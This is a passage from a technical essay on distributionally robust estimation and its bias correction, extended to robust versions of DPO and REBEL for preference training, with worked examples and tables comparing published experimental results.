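A compromise would be to remove only a fraction κ of the bias. Write h for H/τ, the slope of the sensitivity at θ*. In large samples the robust estimate is θ_ERM − ρC⁻¹h, apart from smaller terms. Adding back a fraction κ of the displacement gives

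θ_ERM − (1 − κ)ρC⁻¹h

which is the robust estimate for a radius of (1 − κ)ρ. To first order, then, removing half the bias is the same as halving the radius. At ρ = 0.1 in the running example, the point halfway between the robust estimate and ERM is 0.9497, and the robust estimate at ρ = 0.05 is 0.9499.

The match is less close for larger radii, but with a single coefficient, every value between zero and the ERM estimate is still the robust estimate for some radius. The adjusted coefficient at ρ = 0.5 equals the robust coefficient for a radius of 0.105, while at ρ = 0.7 the equivalent radius is only 0.01. A developer who raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 for more protection and then applies the correction gets a tenth as much protection as before. No choice of ρ gives an equivalent radius above about 0.105.

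Choosing the smaller radius directly is simpler than partly correcting the estimate. With the radius chosen directly, the developer knows which ball the estimate protects against, and the estimate has the lowest possible worst-case loss over that ball. With several coefficients, a partly corrected estimate generally has neither property exactly.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, offer a way to choose the radius. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case loss starts to rise as the ball's radius increases from zero. Varying the radius produces a frontier of estimates on which it is nearly impossible to reduce either the average loss or this sensitivity without increasing the other. They object to setting the radius by a conventional confidence level such as 95 per cent, because that level is unrelated to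 the losses at stake.

In the running example, sensitivity is 2.00 for ERM, 0.98 for the robust estimate at ρ = 0.5 and 1.80 for the adjusted one. Correcting the bias therefore moves the estimate most of the way back along the frontier toward ERM. Overcorrecting could move it past ERM, which amounts to optimism about the future. Gotoh and colleagues report that optimistic solutions can reduce the average loss on new data from the same source, but are more sensitive to a wrong model.

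A point on the frontier can also be judged by its regret, rather than its worst-case loss. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) distinguishes robust risk at the source from the quality of the decision at the target. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any θ could achieve under the distribution in use, so it counts only the avoidable part. The next table gives the regret in two cases, one with no shift and one with the attack of size 0.5 that hurts ERM most.

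| Estimate | Coefficient | Regret, no shift | Regret under the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Adjusted, ρ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

If the developer wants to keep the larger of the two regrets low, the robust estimate with ρ = 0.5 is too cautious, and the adjusted estimate is slightly better. Setting ρ = 0.3 does much better than both, even though the possible attack still has size 0.5. By this standard, reducing the bias somewhat helps, but the correction formula reduces it too much.

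### The weaker certificate

Robust training guarantees that the out-of-sample loss is at most the worst-case loss plus a small residual. When the radius is of order 1/√n, the residual in Gao's bound is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Xie and Huo's Corollary 17 extends the guarantee to the adjusted estimate, but with a larger residual of order 1/√n.

Their proof moves from the adjusted estimate to the robust one, applies the existing guarantee, and moves back. If the loss changes by at most h times the distance between two parameters (a different h from the one above), each move costs at most h‖θ_adj − θ_rob‖. The new residual is therefore

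2h‖θ_adj − θ_rob‖ + (the old residual)

and the distance between the two estimates is of order 1/√n, because it is the estimated bias.

That is also the order of the gap between the worst-case loss and the average loss, which gave the certificate its margin. In the running example with normal data, n = 10,000 and τ = 1.39, the robustness margin is about 0.028. Squared error has no finite h when the data are unbounded, but replacing h with the average size of the loss's slope at the true coefficient, 1.27, gives an extra residual of about 0.035. This allowance for correcting the estimate is larger than the robustness margin and far larger than 1/n, which is 0.0001.

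Xie and Huo leave proving a smaller residual to future work, but a short argument does so under the conditions of the limit theorem. The expected loss on P* has zero gradient at θ*, and both estimates are within order 1/√n of θ*, so their expected losses differ only by order 1/n. Because θ_rob minimises the worst-case loss, its worst-case loss is no higher than the adjusted estimate's. The residual is therefore of order 1/n, and the slower rate in Corollary 17 comes from the proof, not the estimate.

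The remaining difference is a higher ceiling. It is only of order 1/n when the radius is of order 1/√n, but at a fixed radius it does not vanish as n grows. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 1.87 to 2.11.

A developer can compute this ceiling for any parameter, including the ERM estimate, so the corrected model still has a certificate. Lam acknowledges that someone making a high-stakes decision may want a reliable bound even if another estimate has a lower loss. The developer should report the corrected model's ceiling of 2.11, along with the radius, so that person can judge whether it is acceptable. The robust estimate's ceiling of 1.87 doesn't apply to the corrected model.

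### A radius that stays fixed

If ρ stays fixed instead of shrinking like 1/√n, the robust estimate approaches the robust optimum the developer would compute if they knew P* exactly. Blanchet and colleagues review a limit theorem for this case, which has been proved for divergence balls and can be obtained for Wasserstein balls by a similar method. The estimate has no asymptotic bias relative to the robust optimum, so a developer who wants that optimum has no asymptotic bias to correct.

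More data does not eliminate the gap from θ*, and the first-order formula generally removes only part of it. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the general formula gives 0.991 however many data points the developer collects. The remaining error of 0.009 is about one standard error when n is 12,000. With a million points it is nine standard errors, and a standard confidence interval would almost never contain the true coefficient, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

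The version of the correction that uses the residuals avoids this problem in linear regression, but only because squared loss is quadratic. In logistic regression, some bias remains. Suppose the input is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the true coefficient is 2. An order-1 ball with fixed labels gives a penalty of ρ|θ|, and the correction adapted to this penalty adds ρ divided by the curvature of the expected loss at the robust coefficient. At ρ = 0.1, the robust coefficient is 1.27 and the corrected one is 1.85. At ρ = 0.2, they are 0.76 and 1.68. These values assume an unlimited sample, so more data would not remove the remaining shortfalls of 0.15 and 0.32.

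The correction can also fail when the radius ρ shrinks too slowly. The general formula for linear regression leaves a bias of order ρ², which is negligible next to the standard error only if ρ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If ρ equals n^(−1/4) in the running example, the remaining bias is about one standard error, and the mean squared error of the adjusted estimate is twice that of ERM.

Repeating the correction removes more of the error, but the repeated Newton steps only lead to ERM.

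### A robust estimate of zero

The correction is undefined when the robust estimate is exactly zero, and the failure is abrupt. In the running example, the general formula gives 0.99 at ρ = 0.70, where the robust coefficient is 0.02, but is undefined at ρ = 0.71, where the coefficient is zero.

With one feature of variance 1, the robust coefficient is zero whenever the feature's correlation with the label is no greater than the radius ρ. In the running example, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the coefficient is zero once the radius reaches that value. If the correlation were 0.2, the coefficient would be zero at a radius of 0.2, so the correction may be unavailable even for modest shifts when features are weakly informative.

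When the robust estimate is zero, no formula can recover the coefficient from it alone. The penalty has a kink at zero, so a range of training losses give the same estimate. The developer would have to return to the data and fit ERM.

Adversarial training can estimate some coefficients as exactly zero and others as nonzero when the adversary can move every feature of each data point at once by up to a set amount. The resulting penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) studies this case with a maximum perturbation that shrinks like n^(−γ), where n is the sample size. At γ = ½, the probability that a coefficient whose true value is zero is estimated as exactly zero stays positive as n goes to infinity. Other kinds of perturbation don't have this property.

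The limiting distribution is then no longer normal, because it has positive probability at a single value. Subtracting an estimated mean would turn estimates that are exactly zero into small nonzero numbers, so a researcher could no longer use the zeros to tell which features matter.

Xie and Huo therefore propose a different remedy, adaptive adversarial training. It first fits a model by ERM, then uses the ERM coefficients to weight how far the adversary may move each feature. In large samples, the method correctly identifies which coefficients are nonzero. In experiments with linear and logistic regression, it estimated the coefficients more accurately than ordinary adversarial training.

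The two-step estimator is also asymptotically unbiased when γ is between ½ and 1, but only because it has almost no robustness left. At those rates, the perturbation allowed to the adversary shrinks faster than 1/√n, and by the same paper's limit theorem ordinary adversarial training already has the same limit as ERM. The second step improves the choice of features. Its weights are chosen for accuracy on P*, however, and needn't match the features that a real adversary could change.

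### When the curvature has no inverse

Xie and Huo assume that the loss is smooth and convex, that the curvature C_n has an inverse, and that the loss at the robust estimate is sensitive to the inputs for at least some data points. Large neural networks can violate all of these assumptions.

Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. The best parameter is therefore not unique, and the curvature there is zero in the direction of this change, so the curvature matrix has no inverse. Inverting it would be impractical for a large model anyway, because with eight billion parameters the matrix has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

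Linear regression has the same problem when there are more features than data points, because many coefficient vectors then fit the sample perfectly. For a small enough radius, the robust estimate is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. All the residuals are zero, so the loss isn't sensitive to its inputs and H_n is undefined. For a large enough radius, the estimate is zero, and the correction fails there too. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) proves equivalences between solutions for both small and large ambiguity sets in a general class of such problems.

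Adding a small constant to the curvature would make it invertible. But in directions that the data don't constrain, the size of the correction would depend almost entirely on that constant, so the developer would be exchanging a bias whose source is known for an arbitrary one.

Even when the inverse exists, removing the bias can increase the error if the number of parameters is close to the number of data points. Suppose a regression has 90 independent standard normal features, 100 data points, noise of standard deviation 1 and a true coefficient vector of length 1. The expected squared error of least squares is 90/9, or 10, while setting every coefficient to zero gives an error of 1. Correcting a nonzero robust estimate with the residual version would bring the error back to 10.

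Lam's theorem doesn't rule out this advantage for biased estimates, because it holds the number of parameters fixed while the sample grows. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) shows that adversarial training with a limit on the change in each feature is statistically optimal when the number of parameters is large. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) lets the number of parameters grow in proportion to the sample. If the features are independent and normal, the squared error of the robust estimate can then be found by solving an optimisation problem with at most four unknown numbers. Comparing radii to find one that gives an accurate estimate therefore takes little computation, so a developer in this setting can tune the bias instead of removing it.

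## What do these results say about training on human preferences?

When a policy is log-linear, DPO is logistic regression, so the theory of robust regression applies to it directly. A robust policy makes weaker distinctions between answers than ordinary DPO would, and Xie and Huo's adjustment restores their strength. Large language models break several of the theory's assumptions, so the case for training them robustly rests mainly on experiments. Those experiments show uneven gains, and the researchers chose which distribution shifts to test.

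### DPO as logistic regression

A log-linear policy scores each response by a weighted sum of known features ψ(x, y), such as its length or the number of sources it cites:

π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) / Σ exp(θ·ψ(x, y′))

The sum runs over every possible response y′. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the sum cancels, just as Z(x) did. Write v for the feature difference ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂). If the reference policy has the same form with parameter θ_ref, the loss when the annotator chooses y₁ is

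−log σ(ω·v), where ω = β(θ − θ_ref)

This is logistic regression with input v, coefficients ω and no intercept. The reward gap between the two answers is ω·v, so ω describes how much annotators appear to value each feature. The temperature β matters only when the developer converts the coefficients into a policy, θ = θ_ref + ω/β.

If the adversary can move v but not the labels, robust training pulls ω towards zero, which pulls the policy towards the reference policy. Let p be the probability that annotators choose y₁, and ω* the true coefficients. For an order-2 ball, the earlier formula gives a large-sample bias in θ of

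−(ρ/β) √E[p(1−p)] (E[p(1−p)vvᵀ])⁻¹ ω*/‖ω*‖

The adjustment adds an estimate of this amount back.

The formula assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that is linear in the features. The best policy must differ from the reference, because otherwise ω* is zero and the formula divides by zero. The data must also contain many more independent comparisons than features, which is doubtful when 20 people supply most of a data set.

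A reward model comes close to these conditions if the developer freezes its network and trains only the last layer. The network then supplies the features, and the Bradley-Terry loss is again the loss for logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. With 4,096 features, the curvature matrix has about 17 million entries, and a computer can invert it easily. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change along with the parameters, the loss is no longer convex, and the proof no longer applies.

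As in linear regression, the bias can move weight to a correlated feature that has no effect, and this is a bigger problem for preferences than for prediction. Suppose annotators value accuracy and don't care about length, but the differences in accuracy and length between answers have a correlation of 0.5. If the preferences are mild, so that p(1−p) is nearly constant, the formula gives length about half of the weight that accuracy loses. A reward model with these coefficients would still rank most pairs correctly, but it would reward a policy for writing longer answers, which the annotators don't value.

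### A single feature

Return to the developer who asks people to choose between a short answer and a long one. Suppose 88 per cent choose the short one, so its true lead in reward is 2. Let the adversary change this share by up to ρ. If ω is positive, the worst case is a fall of ρ, which adds ρω to the loss. (Moving the feature differences in an order-1 ball with fixed labels gives the same penalty, so the coefficients match those of the earlier logistic example.) The robust coefficient satisfies

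σ(ω) = 0.88 − ρ

as long as the right-hand side is above one half. In other words, the robust policy learns the preferences of the most unfavourable population in the ball.

| Estimate at ρ = 0.1 | Reward lead of the short answer | Implied share preferring it | Loss, no shift | Loss if the share falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.365 | 0.565 |
| Robust | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.399 | 0.526 |
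| Adjusted | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.366 | 0.552 |

The adjustment restores most of the reward lead and gives up about two-thirds of the reduction in worst-case loss.

Robust estimation removes weak preferences. If only 58 per cent of people prefer short answers, a ball of radius 0.1 includes populations in which most people prefer long ones, so the robust coefficient is zero. The policy then keeps the reference policy's tendency towards short or long answers, and the adjustment is undefined.

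The effect on what the policy writes depends on β. Suppose the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often. At β = 1, the three policies write short answers 88, 78 and 86 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, a common setting, dividing ω by β raises even the robust lead from 1.27 to 12.7, and all three write short answers more than 99.999 per cent of the time. At this setting, robust training barely changes the policy's behaviour, even though it changes the implied reward considerably.

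With one feature, the developer could get the robust policy from ordinary DPO by raising β from 1 to 1.57, because 2/1.57 is 1.27. Robustness then has the same effect as a stronger pull towards the reference policy. With several features the effects differ, because the robust penalty also changes the direction of ω. Even so, an experiment that compares robust and ordinary DPO at the same β can't show how much of a gain comes from robustness and how much from staying closer to the reference policy.

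A KL ball of radius 0.039 produces the same robust policy, because it lets the adversary lower the share from 0.88 to 0.78 by giving more weight to the annotators who chose the long answer. In the earlier regression with normal noise, a KL ball of any size left the coefficient unchanged. Here, the annotators who chose the long answer have the highest losses, and giving them more weight changes which coefficient fits best.

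### The guarantees for Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO

Xu and colleagues study two robust versions of DPO. Wasserstein DPO minimises the worst DPO loss over a Wasserstein ball of joint distributions of prompts, response pairs and labels, and KL DPO does the same over a KL ball. For the theory, they assume a log-linear policy, features of length at most 1, and a parameter θ of length at most B.

They also need a coverage assumption. For some λ > 0, every distribution Q in the ball must satisfy

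E_Q[vvᵀ] ≥ λI

where I is the identity matrix. This means that in every direction of feature space, the paired responses must differ by a mean squared amount of at least λ. If every pair had two answers of the same length, nobody could learn from the data whether people like long answers.

Because the assumption covers every distribution in the ball, it also limits the radius. A feature difference has length at most 2, so its mean squared length is at most 4. That total is divided among d directions, so the direction with the least variation has at most 4/d. If distance means Euclidean distance between feature differences, an adversary with an order-2 ball can remove all variation in that direction once the radius reaches 2/√d, which violates the assumption. With 1,000 features, this happens by a radius of about 0.063, and possibly sooner. Xu and colleagues call the assumption moderately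 restrictive, but it seems more restrictive than that for a method meant to handle large shifts.

Under these assumptions, they bound the distance between the robust estimate θ_rob and the robust optimum θ_opt, the parameter that robust training would choose with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_rob − θ_opt‖² ≤ √( 8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n) )

Here K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) is the highest possible loss, and γ = β²σ(4βB)σ(−4βB) is a lower limit on the curvature. The error is the square root of the left-hand side, so it shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. To halve the bound on the error, a developer needs 16 times as much data for Wasserstein DPO and four times as much for DPO.

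The constants make the bound hard to use. With β = 0.1, B = 10, λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and as many comparisons as the HH data contain (169,352), the bound puts the robust estimate within 55 of the robust optimum. This rules nothing out, because two parameters of length at most 10 are never more than 20 apart. The bound only becomes informative at about 9.5 million comparisons. The bound for KL DPO shrinks at the same rate but has an additional constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

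The slow rate comes from the method of proof. Xu and colleagues first show that the worst-case loss on the sample is within order n^(−1/2) of its value under P*. The loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so an error of ε in the loss allows an error of order √ε in the position of the minimum. For ordinary DPO they instead work with the slope of the loss, which has a simple formula. An error of ε in the slope moves the minimum by an amount proportional to ε. They leave a faster rate for robust DPO as an open question.

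Sahu and Wells (2026) point out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that the proof also has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss is accurate for a θ fixed in advance, then apply this result to the robust estimate, which depends on the sample. A valid proof has to control the error for every θ at once. Sahu and Wells do this for a related method, and the number of features d then appears explicitly in the rate. The proof for DPO can probably be repaired too, but the bound would be larger.

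More importantly for a developer, the theorem concerns distance to θ_opt, not to θ*, the parameter that best fits the true preferences. In the one-feature example, the robust reward lead converges to 1.27 as the data grows, while the true lead is 2. The theorem also holds when the ball is so large that θ_opt is the reference policy, in which case robust training learns nothing from the preference data. It gives no bound on how much a particular group of new users will like the result.

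Xu and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends to neural networks that are smooth and twice differentiable, but the proof also needs strong convexity, which those conditions don't guarantee. Like the bias formula, the guarantee applies to a simplified model of the policies that developers train.

### From the theorem to a training run

Nobody can search over all distributions of text, so Xu and colleagues train on approximations. For Wasserstein DPO they add the earlier gradient penalty, ρ₀ √(average of ‖∇ℓ‖²), to the average DPO loss. The penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but a prompt or response reaches the model as a list of integers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a loss has no gradient with respect to an integer. The model's first layer converts each integer into a vector called an embedding, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient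 with respect to the embeddings instead. The training program therefore computes two gradients, one with respect to the embeddings and one with respect to the parameters.

Moving an embedding slightly often produces a point that doesn't correspond to any text, and the move may not resemble a change of users. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists a badly chosen transport cost among the modelling choices that can make them fail. Here the transport cost is whatever distance the embedding layer learned.

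A second approximation removes the square root. Large models train on small batches spread over many machines, and the square root is noisy when the average inside it covers only a few examples. Xu and colleagues therefore add ρ₀‖∇ℓ‖² to the loss of each comparison. They justify this by noting that √x is less than x when x is above 1, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one. When the mean squared gradient is below 1, the new penalty is smaller than the old one.

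The change also affects the meaning of ρ₀. If S is the square root in the original penalty, the slope of S² is 2S times the slope of S, so for small penalties ρ₀S² has the same effect as a Wasserstein penalty of radius 2Sρ₀. When S is 0.1, for example, ρ₀ = 0.005 corresponds to a radius of 0.001. Because S changes during training, ρ₀ doesn't correspond to a fixed ball, and a correction that used ρ₀ as the radius would remove the wrong amount of bias.

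| | In the theorem | In the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Log-linear | Neural network |
| What the adversary can change | Prompts, responses and labels | Embeddings only |
| Radius | Any fixed size that keeps coverage | Approximation proved for radii of order 1/√n |
| Robustness term | Exact worst case | ρ₀ times the mean squared gradient |

The second row matters most for preference shift, because when new users disagree with the annotators, the labels change while the text may stay the same. The theorem covers this case directly, but the training penalty changes the text and keeps the label fixed. It therefore covers the case only to the extent that changing the text approximates a change of opinion.

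KL DPO is simpler and stays closer to its theory. It weights each comparison in a batch in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the comparison's current loss, and trains on the weighted loss. A low τ concentrates the weight on the comparisons with the highest loss. If two losses differ by 0.05, the higher one gets 1.65 times the weight at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005, the value Xu and colleagues used for their larger models. At that value, a few comparisons can carry almost all of a batch's weight. Some of these will be minority preferences and others mistakes, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

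### Tests on chosen shifts

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write text that expresses emotions. A classifier scores each text for fear and anger, and the reward is a mixture, α × anger + (1 − α) × fear. They generate the training labels at α = 0.1, which mostly rewards fear, and raise α towards 1 in the evaluation. DPO does best near the training mixture and gets much worse as the evaluation shifts towards anger. Both robust methods stay fairly level and do better than DPO under the shift. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of scores.

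For this mixture, the average reward is a weighted average of the policy's mean anger score and its mean fear score, so each policy's curve is a straight line determined by those two scores. A level line means that the two scores are similar. Since the training labels mostly reward fear, a policy can get a level line by learning the training preference less strongly, which is what the one-feature example predicts. Xu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary DPO with a larger β would do as well. Sahu and Wells repeated the test with 64 held-out prompts and described the two robust DPO methods' improvement over plain DPO as modest.

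The second experiment uses ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model on labels from pairs of these qualities, then scored it on five measures, three of which they hadn't used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three pairs of qualities. They trained every model for four epochs, or passes through the data. In their next experiment, DPO on the same base model did best after two epochs and slightly worse after four. Some of the robust methods' advantage may therefore come from less overfitting, which is useful but isn't protection against distribution shift.

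In both experiments the researchers chose the shift, and one automatic scorer supplied both the training labels and the evaluation. No new people judged the answers, and the researchers didn't search for the shift that would hurt the robust policy most. They also didn't measure how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, so we can't tell whether the test distribution falls inside the ball.

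The third experiment measures general ability with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests. The table gives the share of points on four of them: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). On the remaining two tests, no method in the table differs from DPO by more than 0.04.

| Model size and method | IFEval | MATH | GPQA | MuSR |
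|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO after two epochs | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1B, Wasserstein DPO (ρ₀ = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1B, KL DPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3B, Wasserstein DPO (ρ₀ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3B, KL DPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 8B, KL DPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
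| 8B, KL DPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

KL DPO improves instruction following at every size, and maths at the two larger sizes. But on the eight-billion-parameter model it lowers the MuSR score from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36. Nearly all of this fall comes from two of the three MuSR tasks, tracking where objects are and assigning people to teams. The Wasserstein method, which has the closest connection to the statistical theory, has smaller gains, and Xu and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test it on the eight-billion-parameter model.

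The DPO baseline at 8B looks weak, scoring 0.03 on maths when a model an eighth of its size scores 0.08. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same base model with ordinary DPO for a single epoch, also on answers scored by ArmoRM. Their model got 75 per cent on IFEval, 20 per cent on maths and 38 per cent on MuSR, close to Xu and colleagues' results with KL DPO. The two training procedures differ in other ways, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain at 8B could be due to a poor DPO run.

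### Fitting rewards instead of choices

Sahu and Wells apply DRO to a different training method, REBEL. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The next policy then minimises

( (1/η)[change in log-probability of y₁ − change in log-probability of y₂] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )²

where η sets the size of the update. For a log-linear policy, the first bracket is the change in θ times v. REBEL is therefore linear regression on feature differences, with the gap in reward as its label. If the adversary can move only v, the earlier results for squared loss carry over, including the one that the residual version of the adjustment returns ordinary least squares exactly.

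The ball now surrounds the responses and scores of a single training round, so it protects against errors in that round's data. Whether it also protects new users depends on the reward model, since a policy can't learn preferences that the scores don't reflect.

Squared loss simplifies the theory because, unlike the logistic loss, it keeps its curvature when the policy becomes confident. Sahu and Wells first prove that the squared error shrinks like √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is comparable to the rate for Wasserstein DPO. They then bound the error in the slope of the robust loss instead of its value, and obtain d/n, the usual rate for ordinary regression, for Wasserstein and KL balls. The proof requires coverage in every round and technical conditions on the worst-case distributions.

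Sahu and Wells conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. This is true of how fast the estimate approaches the robust optimum, but the gap between that optimum and θ* remains. In their introduction they also extend the fast rate to Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO, but in their conclusion they call this a conjecture that depends on conditions still to be checked.

Their most useful experiment tests a shift between two real sources of preferences. They trained on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's scores and tested on human comparisons from the HH data, without training on HH. A policy wins a comparison if training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

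| Method | Win rate, 1B model | Win rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KL DPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every robust method beats its ordinary counterpart, but the gains of Wasserstein DPO, 1.4 and 1.3 points, are smaller than the margin of error of about 1.5 points reported for each figure. Switching from DPO to ordinary REBEL helps slightly more than making DPO robust with a Wasserstein ball. The measure also compares probabilities of existing responses, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the robust policies' own responses.

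### Choosing what may shift

A developer must also decide which part of the data the adversary may change. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a total variation ball. They trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must score the better of two responses higher. The table shows results for a reward model built on Google's small Gemma-2B model.

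| Radius ρ | Average accuracy | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 44.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 33.5% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

At a radius of 0.2, the average gain is about the size of its standard error, and accuracy rises on reasoning but falls on hard chat questions. At 0.4, average accuracy drops by more than 11 points. The one-feature example predicts this kind of drop. In a total variation ball, a preference held by a share p of annotators disappears once the radius ρ exceeds p − ½. A radius of 0.4 therefore erases every preference with less than 90 per cent agreement, and few preferences about chat responses have more agreement than that.

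*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that only the labels need protection, because collecting more data reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses but doesn't make human preferences less noisy. Its adversary can therefore change the probability that people prefer one response to another, but not the prompts or responses themselves. This makes the ball much smaller and avoids the need to define a distance between texts. However, more data from the same source reduces only sampling error, not the shift that occurs when a model trained on English prompts receives Hindi ones.

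A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can limit the adversary to changing the mix of groups. Ramesh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as group robust preference optimisation, which computes a separate DPO loss for each group and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. Like other kinds of reweighting, it can't protect a group that is missing from the data, and it also doesn't account for changes within a group.

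Jian and Yang's method, TPO, lets the adversary change the mix of groups, move the embedding of each prompt, and flip a fraction of the labels, with a separate radius for each. Allowing a fraction ρ of flips adds ρ × max(m, 0) to the loss, where m is the DPO margin, the chosen response's lead in reward. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss on a comparison by widening the margin, but with this penalty the best margin for a single comparison is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 at ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 at ρ = 0.05. Once ρ reaches ½, the best margin is zero. Jian and Yang prove that the estimate approaches its robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is now the size of the smallest group, so a small group of annotators limits the guarantee for everyone.

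Jian and Yang tested TPO on the emotion data with four shifts: a new mix of six groups, synonyms in the prompts, a new mixture of two rewards, and all three together. The groups are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B in predicting which response the reward prefers. Group-robust DPO is TPO with only the group component, which they note is equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method.

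| Method | Qwen, no shift | Qwen, three shifts together | LLaMA, no shift | LLaMA, three shifts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Group-robust DPO | 84.9% | 82.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% |

On Qwen, Wasserstein DPO behaves as the theory would suggest, scoring 2.0 points below DPO without a shift and 1.6 points above it when all three shifts occur. Accuracy on the worst group without a shift also rises, from 77.8 to 84.1 per cent. On LLaMA, Wasserstein DPO again loses accuracy without a shift but does not gain when all three occur, and it trails DPO on nine of the ten measures that Jian and Yang report. Group-robust DPO makes little difference even under the group shift it was designed for, gaining 1.2 points on Qwen and 0.4 on LLaMA.

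TPO has the highest average accuracy in every setting on both models. On Qwen it reaches 87.0 per cent without a shift and 85.3 per cent under the three shifts together, so it avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy without a shift and robustness to one. The benchmark favours TPO, though, because each shift in the test corresponds to one of its components. Results for the single-component versions cast doubt on the idea that matching the component to the shift is what matters. Under the change of reward on Qwen, the version that only moves prompt embeddings gets 85.0 per cent, while the version that only flips labels, which Jian and Yang designed for this shift, gets 83.3 per cent. This is also evidence against protecting only the labels. A plausible explanation is that moving the embeddings works as general regularisation on a small model, whatever the shift.

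On the leaderboard tests, TPO changes most scores by less than a point relative to DPO. The main exception is the instruction-following score, which rises from 75.4 to as much as 79.6 per cent on the 8B model.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the adversary to parts of a response. The method builds on a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each token separately. It splits each response at tokens to which the model gave a low probability, then gives more weight to the spans with a high loss, using a KL or chi-squared ball. In a long calculation, this emphasizes the steps where the model is likely to go wrong. The ball contains reweighted pieces of the model's own responses, so it does not directly represent a change in who uses the model or what they like.

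They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 maths problems. The chi-squared version raised accuracy from 73.2 to 78.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 18.0 to 22.4 per cent on the harder MATH-500. On a Spanish translation of the school problems, where the shift is in language, it gained only 0.8 points, and the KL version gained 1.6. Without the division into spans, the chi-squared version reached just 18.6 per cent on MATH-500, so most of the gain there depends on the spans. Training took about 16 per cent longer.

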